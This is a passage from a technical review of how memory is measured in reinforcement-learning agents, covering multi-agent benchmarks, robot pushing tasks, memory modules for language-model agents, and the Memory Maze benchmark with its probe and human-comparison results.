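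Gradients are limited evidence because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes. An old image might raise the estimates for all actions equally without changing the agent's preference, or it might matter only when the change is large. The noise and shuffling tests partly address this concern because they measure effects on the relative values of actions and on the chosen action. The main lesson for evaluation is that an agent's decisions can depend on history even when history is useless, which is another reason not to infer that a task needs memory from tests that remove a trained agent's memory, such as the one in Ms. Pac-Man.

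### Memory in cooperative tasks

When several agents work together, each usually sees only part of the situation and has to guess what the others know. Researchers often treat good scores on such tasks as evidence that agents use their histories to make these guesses. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked 37 scenarios from seven popular suites. They count memory as relevant in a scenario only if recurrent agents score higher than memoryless ones and the recurrent agents' actions depend on their histories.

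To compare scores, the researchers trained both kinds of agent ten times under matched conditions and used a statistical test with a 5% threshold. To measure the use of history, they estimated how much an agent's internal state helps to predict its action once the current observation is known. If the observation leaves one bit of uncertainty about the action and the internal state removes a tenth of a bit, the result is 0.1. Such estimates can be above zero by chance, so the researchers shuffled the actions within each episode, repeated the calculation and required the real value to exceed the shuffled average.

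Memory passed both tests in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43%.

| Suite | What the agents do | Scenarios that pass |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | Move to landmarks, sometimes sending messages | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | Fight battles modelled on StarCraft | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, revised maps | The same, with maps meant to hide relevant information | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax | Control different parts of one simulated robot | 1 of 5 |
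| Hanabi | Play a card game in which players cannot see their own cards | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | Cook together in a fully visible kitchen | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cook together with some information hidden | 0 of 11 |

The original Overcooked is a useful check because its agents see everything, and recurrence gave no reliable advantage there. If memory never helped, about two of 37 separate tests would pass by chance at a 5% threshold, far fewer than the 16 that did.

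The failures are harder to interpret. Hanabi hides information by design, and Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain to training methods that make poor use of the recurrent network. The same could be true of Overcooked V2. So in a scenario that fails, a memoryless agent can match these recurrent agents, but a better recurrent agent might still outperform it.

All 37 scenarios met the requirement that actions depend on history, including the five in the fully visible kitchen, so it ruled out nothing. The requirement was easy to meet because a value only had to exceed the average of the shuffled results. Value smearing is another reason to expect this outcome, since recurrent agents learn to depend on history whether or not they need it. The verdicts therefore rest almost entirely on the comparison of scores, and a recurrent network can raise a score for reasons other than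 memory.

Simple Reference, one of the three MPE scenarios, may be a case where recurrence helps agents that have little to remember. Its agents have the relevant information about their goals at every step, and their estimated use of history was only about 0.06, the lowest of the three scenarios, but recurrence still raised the score by 6.5 points. In Simple Spread, where agents have to infer which landmarks the others are heading for, the use of history was highest and the gain was 2.5 points. The points are not on a common scale, so the gains can't be ranked, but a large dependence on history need not come with a large gain. Showing every agent the full state in each scenario would test whether recurrence also helps when there is nothing to remember.

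Hidden facts about the environment also differ from facts that only a teammate knows. Tessera and colleagues tested whether one agent's history helps predict a teammate's action when the teammate's own history is already taken into account. It did in 9 of the 11 Overcooked V2 scenarios, compared with 1 of 5 in the original. The redesign therefore made private information matter to behaviour, even though recurrence did not raise the scores. An agent may need information that its teammate has, but memory cannot supply it if it never appears in the agent's own history.

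### Robots that push blocks

Robotics researchers have begun to use similar comparisons. *Remember what you did?* (2026) introduces Memory-T-Bench, in which a simulated robot pushes T-shaped blocks on a flat surface. The physics of pushing stays the same across the tasks, but the current view reveals less in some than in others. The paper compares two policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. One has no memory. The other, CAMP, produces movements by the same method but adds an LSTM that first learns to reconstruct the robot's past actions. The table shows success rates over 50 trials.

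| Task | What the current view leaves out | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one block to a goal | Nothing important | 94% | 98% |
| Visit three goals in any order | Which goals are done | 56% | 94% |
| Swap two blocks | Where each block started | 74% | 94% |
| Swap two blocks, varied starting positions | Where each block started | 48% | 92% |
| Find the one track with low friction | Which tracks have failed | 62% | 90% |

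The ordinary pushing task is the most informative row because CAMP should have a clear lead there too if it is simply a better policy. The difference was only two trials out of 50, although the memoryless policy's 94% left little room for a larger one. More demonstrations did not make up for the lack of memory. As their number rose from 80 to 320 on the three-goal task, CAMP improved from 42% to 94%, while the memoryless policy fluctuated between 26% and 56%.

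Visiting three goals takes more pushes than visiting one, so the tasks differ in more than how much memory they require. If each push succeeded 94% of the time, three would succeed 83% of the time even with perfect memory. That would explain about 11 of the 38 points that the memoryless policy loses between the first two tasks. Marking completed goals on the surface would isolate the effect of memory.

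How the LSTM is trained matters as much as having one. Training the whole system to imitate actions immediately after the reconstruction stage gave 46% success on the three-goal task, below the memoryless policy. Freezing the LSTM at first and then adjusting it slowly raised success to 94%. On a real robot, CAMP completed the three-goal task in 7 of 10 trials and the memoryless policy in none.

### Memory in language-model agents

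Agents built on large language models keep a growing record of messages, commands and results, and a separate memory module often shortens or searches this record. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such modules by running the same language model on the same tasks with and without the module, and calls the difference in success rates the *memory gain*. Because both runs use the same language model, the gain cannot come from differences in reasoning ability between models.

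With models from 2025, the result depended on the kind of task. On software repairs, a module that summarised the record left Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate unchanged and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 1.0 percentage point and GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.2. On customer-service dialogues, it raised Haiku's rate from 50.0% to 58.7%. On web tasks, a more structured summary raised Haiku's rate from 34.3% to 38.6%, or six more successes in 140. Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily an agent can recover what the summary leaves out. An agent repairing software can reread the files to see its progress, but a customer's request from twenty messages ago appears only in the record.

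The dialogue gain of 8.7 points is less certain than it looks. Xu and colleagues also tested the structured summary on 288 dialogue tasks, where Haiku's rate without a module was 57.6% rather than 50.0%, so the two baselines differ by almost as much as the reported gain. The comparisons on these tasks also test a summary against the original record more than they test memory against no memory, because the module condenses a record that the model could otherwise read. A gain may mean that a shorter record is easier to use.

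Two further sets of tasks come closer to comparing agents with memory to agents without it. In one, the agent has to combine facts found at different stages of a search through scientific texts. Language models can answer many of these questions from their training, and some scored 0.70 to 0.85 without seeing the texts. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced names, numbers and dates with invented ones throughout. After this change, the score without memory on questions requiring five or six linked steps was 0.009, while the best memory module scored 0.518. On three-step questions, the score without memory was still 0.33, so even with invented facts, scores need to be compared with a no-memory control on the same questions.

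Keeping the language model fixed does not completely isolate memory, because a different summary leads the agent to take different actions, which bring it new information and problems. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the memory gain as the effect of a module on a given model, not as a measure of memory as an independent ability.

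## Memory Maze: agents, a human player and probes

Pasukonis and colleagues tried to make memory the main difficulty in a single task, Memory Maze, whereas the comparisons in the last section all need a second agent or a second version of the task. They checked whether they had succeeded by comparing several agents with a human player and by examining what a network's internal state contains.

### The task

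At the start of each episode, the program generates a random maze and places several coloured objects in it. The walls and objects stay in place until the episode ends. The agent sees a small first-person image whose border has the colour of the object it should find. When it touches that object, it earns 1 point and the border changes to the colour of another randomly chosen object. Touching an object of the wrong colour has no effect. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the score is the number of targets the agent reaches in that time.

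Memory Maze comes in four sizes. The smallest maze measures 9 by 9 cells and has three objects and episodes of 1,000 steps. The largest measures 15 by 15 cells and has six objects and episodes of 4,000 steps, or almost 17 minutes at human playing speed. With so few objects, the prompts soon lead the agent back to places it has already visited. According to the package's PyPI page, *Memory Maze*, an agent with a good memory can then take the shortest path, while an agent without memory has to wander until it sees the right colour. The mazes come from the same generator as those in DMLab-30, but they have no skyline, so the agent must also keep track of its own position.

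Pasukonis and colleagues list four requirements for a memory benchmark:

1. It should isolate long-term memory from other difficulties, such as exploration and credit assignment.
2. An average person should find it challenging but solvable.
3. It should require remembering several pieces of information, not just one bit or one position.
4. It should be open source and easy to use.

Memory Maze clearly meets the last two criteria, because an agent has to remember several objects, the walls and its own position, and anyone can install the software with one command.

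The first requirement is harder to meet. When the agent happens to start near its target, it gets an easy first reward and learns to walk towards an object it can see. It can then improve by remembering where the objects are.

Lucky starts make early training easier, but the agent still has to search every new maze, and a better search raises its score even if its memory doesn't improve. Pasukonis and colleagues estimate that an efficient search should take no longer than reaching a few targets, but an agent may not search efficiently. The agent also still has to assign credit over up to 225 steps, according to Ni and colleagues. One of the agents below has a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 225 steps away to about 0.10 of its value.

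### Scores after 100 million steps

The original study tested two kinds of agent. IMPALA has an LSTM and learns its policy directly from rewards. Dreamer learns a *world model*, a recurrent network that predicts what the agent will see and which rewards it will receive, and then trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps.

Dreamer's world model trains on sequences of 48 steps and normally starts each one from a blank state. In a second version, Pasukonis and colleagues trained it on each episode's sequences in order, starting each sequence from the state in which the previous one ended. They call this version TBTT, for truncated backpropagation through time, because the gradients still stop at the start of each sequence. A third version also learned to predict where the objects were.

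For comparison, one person played ten episodes at each size. An oracle, which has the whole map from the start and follows the shortest path to each target, sets an upper limit.

| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, blank state | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
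| Dreamer, carried-over state | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, carried-over state, trained to predict object locations | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

In the smallest maze, Dreamer with the carried-over state reaches a target every 30 steps on average, compared with 38 for the human and 29 for the oracle. In the largest, Dreamer needs more than 700 steps per target, while IMPALA needs 226 and the human 59.

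IMPALA does worse than this version of Dreamer in the two smaller mazes and better in the two larger ones. Pasukonis and colleagues speculate that IMPALA retains only what helps it earn rewards, while Dreamer's world model tries to remember everything. But IMPALA also collected its experience from 128 copies of the maze at once, compared with 8 for Dreamer, and they describe this as important for its performance in the larger mazes, so we can't tell how much of its lead there comes from memory.

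### Does memory limit the scores?

Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory is the main challenge, and they have three pieces of evidence from the maze itself.

The human player collected few rewards early in each episode and many more later. This slow phase lasted longer in larger mazes, which suggests the player had to see the objects several times before remembering them. The pattern is good evidence that memory helps a person in this task, since the maze doesn't change during an episode and the player had practised the controls beforehand. It is weaker evidence about the agents, whose scores might be low for reasons other than poor memory. Plotting each agent's rewards over the episode would test this.

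Carrying over the state raised Dreamer's average score at every size, by 5 points in the smallest maze and by about 10 in the middle two. In the largest, the gain of 1.5 was about as large as the variation between training runs. Carrying over the state should help memory because, with three objects and 30 steps per target, the same object comes up about every 90 steps, nearly twice the length of a training sequence. A world model that starts each sequence from a blank state is therefore rarely trained to use what the agent saw on its last visit.

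Another possible explanation is that the world model does badly because old states are unfamiliar to it, even if they contain the right information. A model trained from blank states has never been in a state more than 48 steps old, but during play its state keeps running for 1,000 steps or more. Carrying over the state would fix both problems.

Training the world model to predict object locations gives the clearest result. It raises the agent's score from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11-by-11 maze, about the same as the human's 44.3, and from 21.4 to 37.3 in the 13-by-13 maze. The extra training changes what the recurrent state contains, but the state is no larger and the agent gets no additional information during play. The original agent therefore had enough room to store more useful information but hadn't learned to do so.

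This training may improve more than memory. To predict where the objects are, the network also has to recognise them in a small image, judge their distance and keep track of its own movement. A useful control would train the network to predict the locations of only the objects in view. If that produced most of the gain, better perception would be the more likely explanation.

In the largest maze, the extra training raises Dreamer's score only to 14.7, below the 17.7 that IMPALA reaches without it. Either Dreamer still remembers too little there, or something else also limits its score.

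### Evidence that more memory does not always help

In two cases, a larger memory did not raise scores, although one might expect it to if memory limits them. Pasukonis and colleagues tried a larger LSTM in IMPALA and found no improvement. *AGaLiTe* (2023), a paper about a more efficient transformer, compares versions of the Gated Transformer-XL that store 64, 128 or 256 past steps. In the 13-by-13 maze, all three ended with similar scores, although some runs with the smallest memory learned more slowly.

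The same transformer did benefit from more memory in a T-maze. With 128 stored steps, it failed in corridors longer than 120 steps, while with 256 it succeeded at every length up to 200. *AGaLiTe* suggests that Memory Maze may be too difficult for the agents to use their long-term memory, perhaps because rewards are rare.

It is also possible that none of the three memories was large enough. IMPALA takes about 109 steps per target in the 13-by-13 maze. With five objects, an agent at that pace has to find the same object again about every 545 steps, so a memory of 256 steps would usually be too short to include the last visit, as would a memory of 64. This is a rough estimate, because a transformer with several layers can pass on some information from further back, and an agent may happen to see an object between visits. Memory may therefore limit an agent's performance on a task even if doubling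 it makes no difference. Telling these explanations apart would require testing a window of 1,000 steps or more.

The original comparison of scores also lacks a memoryless agent. The oracle provides an upper bound, but without a memoryless baseline it is unclear how many of IMPALA's 17.7 points in the largest maze required memory. An agent without memory may not score close to zero, given how well a memoryless network did in POPGym's mazes. Training IMPALA without its LSTM would settle the question.

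### Reading a map out of the internal state

A low score can mean either that an agent has forgotten the maze or that it remembers the maze but plays badly. To examine memory separately, Pasukonis and colleagues trained separate networks, called probes, to read facts about the maze from a frozen internal state.

The Memory Maze probe experiments used recordings of 30,000 walks through 9-by-9 mazes and another 30,000 through 15-by-15 mazes, each 1,000 steps long. A scripted program produced the walks by choosing random points in the maze and walking to them. World models were trained on these recordings to predict images, and their weights were then frozen. A probe with four hidden layers was then trained to predict either the wall layout or the object locations. Because the probe's errors could not change the world model, the probe could use only the information the model already contained.

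The results are averages over the second half of each walk, because the model may not have seen much of the maze in the first half. The table gives the percentage of cells that the probe correctly identified as wall or open space, and the mean squared error for the objects (lower is better).

| What the prediction is based on | Walls, 9×9 | Walls, 15×15 | Objects, 9×9 | Objects, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
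| Nothing (the same guess for every maze) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Dreamer's world model, blank state | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| Dreamer's world model, carried-over state | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Recurrent network trained directly on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

The wall percentages look high because many cells are the same in most mazes, so error counts are easier to compare. In the small maze, the probe gets about 13 of the 81 cells wrong from the current image and 5 from the world model with the carried-over state. In the large maze, it gets about 48 of 225 cells wrong from the image and 44 from the world model, so the model's memory of the walls hardly helps.

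The world model remembers the objects better than the walls. In the large maze, using its state reduces the error for objects from 56.2 to 33.8, almost half of the way to the error of the network trained on the answers. For the walls, the reduction is less than a fifth of the way. Someone who looked only at the wall results would conclude that the model remembers almost nothing about large mazes.

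Even the network trained on the answers identifies only 88.5% of the cells in the large maze. The walks there last 1,000 steps, a quarter of a normal episode, so they may miss parts of the maze. The rest of the shortfall may come from the network itself. It is unclear how close to 100% a perfect memory could get.

Pasukonis and colleagues also checked that the probe was not too powerful. With an untrained world model, it did only slightly better than guessing the same layout every time, so its success with trained models depends on what they have learned to store. A linear probe did poorly, partly because it cannot combine the internal state with the agent's position. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, because the information may be stored in a form the probe cannot decode.

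The probes receive the agent's exact position and direction as additional input, whereas an agent playing Memory Maze has to work these out from its own movements and remember them. A good probe result therefore doesn't show that the model can track its position.

*Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025) uses recorded walks from Memory Maze to test recall without a probe. A model receives the images from a walk and then has to generate the views along the same path back to the start. Like the probes, this test measures what a model can reproduce and doesn't require it to find anything.

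### Holding information and using it

A probe can show that a state contains information, but not that the agent uses it. The world models that Pasukonis and colleagues probed had no policy and learned from scripted walks, so they are not the networks in the agents that earned the scores.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, show how much difference an agent's use of information can make. They gave a Dreamer-based agent a separate record of where it had seen each coloured object, then varied how it used this record while training its policy on imagined sequences. Each version trained for one million steps in the 13-by-13 maze.

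| How the agent uses the record | Score |
|---|---|
| As part of its observations only | 14.18 |
| The policy and value estimates also receive the target's direction and distance, updated at every imagined step | 23.37 |
| The network that predicts rewards receives them too | 30.37 |

All three versions keep the same kind of record, so a probe for object locations would find them in each. Yet the score more than doubles from the first version to the third. Only the first and third versions had an extra training term for predicting rewards. These agents are not directly comparable with the others in this section because Li and colleagues trained the object detector on labels from the simulator.

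A better way to test whether the agent uses its stored record of an object's location would be to change the record and see where the agent goes. If it heads for the false location, it is using the record. If it still walks straight to the object, it must be relying on something else.

### What the human score measures

The human scores come from one person, who had played first-person games but had never seen Memory Maze. The player practised for several episodes before the ten recorded ones at each size. The standard error of 4.0 points in the largest maze reflects only how much this player's results varied from episode to episode, so it doesn't show how well other people would do.

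Pasukonis and colleagues had only one human player, so they can show that a person can do the task, but not what an average person would score. People's scores can vary widely on such tasks. In POPGym Arcade, Wang and colleagues tested five people, who averaged 0.46 on the medium level of Battleship with partial information, with a reported spread of 0.58.

The human score also reflects steering skill as well as memory. The player reached between 74% and 77% of the oracle's score at every size. If forgetting caused most of the shortfall, this share would probably fall as the number of objects doubled, although the longer episodes also give the player more time to learn the maze. Slow or inefficient steering could explain much of the shortfall. In the smallest maze, a player who knew the whole map from the start but took 30% more steps than necessary would score 26.8, almost exactly the human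 result. An agent can therefore beat the human by moving more efficiently, without remembering more.

Agents also get far more practice. At four steps per second, 100 million steps amount to 289 days of continuous play.

### Later results

The first scores depended partly on how long the agents had trained. When Pasukonis and colleagues extended IMPALA's training in the largest maze from 100 million to 400 million steps, its score rose from 17.7 to 27.7 with the same LSTM. By then it was improving more slowly, and its score was still far below the human player's.

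Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced the recurrent network in a newer version of Dreamer with a *state-space model*. This model updates its internal state by a linear rule, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x is the old state, u is the new input, and A and B are learned matrices. Because the rule is linear, training can process all the steps of a long sequence in parallel. Their agent, R2I (Recall to Imagine), passed the human score in the three smaller mazes after up to 400 million steps, but not in the largest.

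The highest scores so far come from Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent keeps training while it plays. At the start of each test episode, it copies its trained weights. At every step, it updates the copy on a mixture of old training data and what it has just seen in the current maze, and improves its policy in the updated world model. It discards the copy at the end of the episode. The agent therefore stores its memory of the maze in the network's weights as well as in its internal state.

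| Agent | Training steps | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| R2I | 100 million | 32.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| R2I | 400 million | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I, still training during the test | 400 million | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human score passed? | | Yes, in 2022 | Yes, in 2024 | Yes, in 2024 | No |

The R2I scores in the table are from Burchi and colleagues, who retrained the agent. These scores depend heavily on training time. In the 13-by-13 maze, R2I's score is well below the human's after 100 million steps but above the human's after 400 million. In the largest maze, the best agent reaches 80% of the human score and 62% of the oracle's.

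Two other studies add little to this comparison. *Memo* includes a preliminary test, in the smallest maze only, where a transformer that summarises its past matched one that had access to the whole episode. *ForagerSim* (2026) imitates the layout of the largest maze in a different simulator but lets the agent collect the objects in any order. The agent therefore does not have to return to an object of a particular colour, so the scores are not comparable.

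### Better memory or something else?

The gain from training during the test is fairly good evidence that memory limits R2I in the largest maze. The gain grows as the agent sees more of the maze, and after 4,000 steps the agent collects rewards 53.7% faster than the ordinary R2I. Burchi and colleagues also tested whether extra computation alone could explain the gain, and found that the agent's score did not improve when it continued to train only on old data from other mazes.

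They ran this control in Memory Maze 2D, a version of the task in which the agent sees the three-by-three block of cells around it from above. This makes seeing and steering much easier but still requires the agent to remember the maze. The table compares the largest maze in the two versions. The agents trained for 100 million steps, except that R2I trained for 400 million in the 3D maze.

| Player | 2D | 2D, training during the test | 3D | 3D, training during the test |
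|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 201.0 | – | 67.7 | – |
| DreamerV3 | 46.2 | 185.0 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| R2I | 171.6 | 244.3 | 42.0 | 54.1 |

Improving the memory of DreamerV3, the newer version of Dreamer, by training it during the test quadruples its score in the 2D maze but adds only 2 points in the 3D maze. Memory was clearly a large part of its problem in 2D. In 3D, it may have learned too little about seeing and moving for a better memory to help, or it may have been unable to learn the layout from first-person images in time.

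R2I passes the human score in the largest 2D maze but not in the 3D one, so part of its shortfall in 3D may also come from vision or movement. The comparison is not exact, because a person may find it harder to navigate with a view of only nine cells.

Training during the test lets the agent practise in its model of the current maze as well as store information about it, so it changes more than memory. In the largest 2D maze, R2I scored 158.5 when it updated its world model but not its policy, which is lower than its score without training during the test. Burchi and colleagues attribute this to a policy that can no longer interpret the changing internal state. The 12-point gain in the 3D maze therefore comes from both new information about the maze and a policy that has learned to use it.
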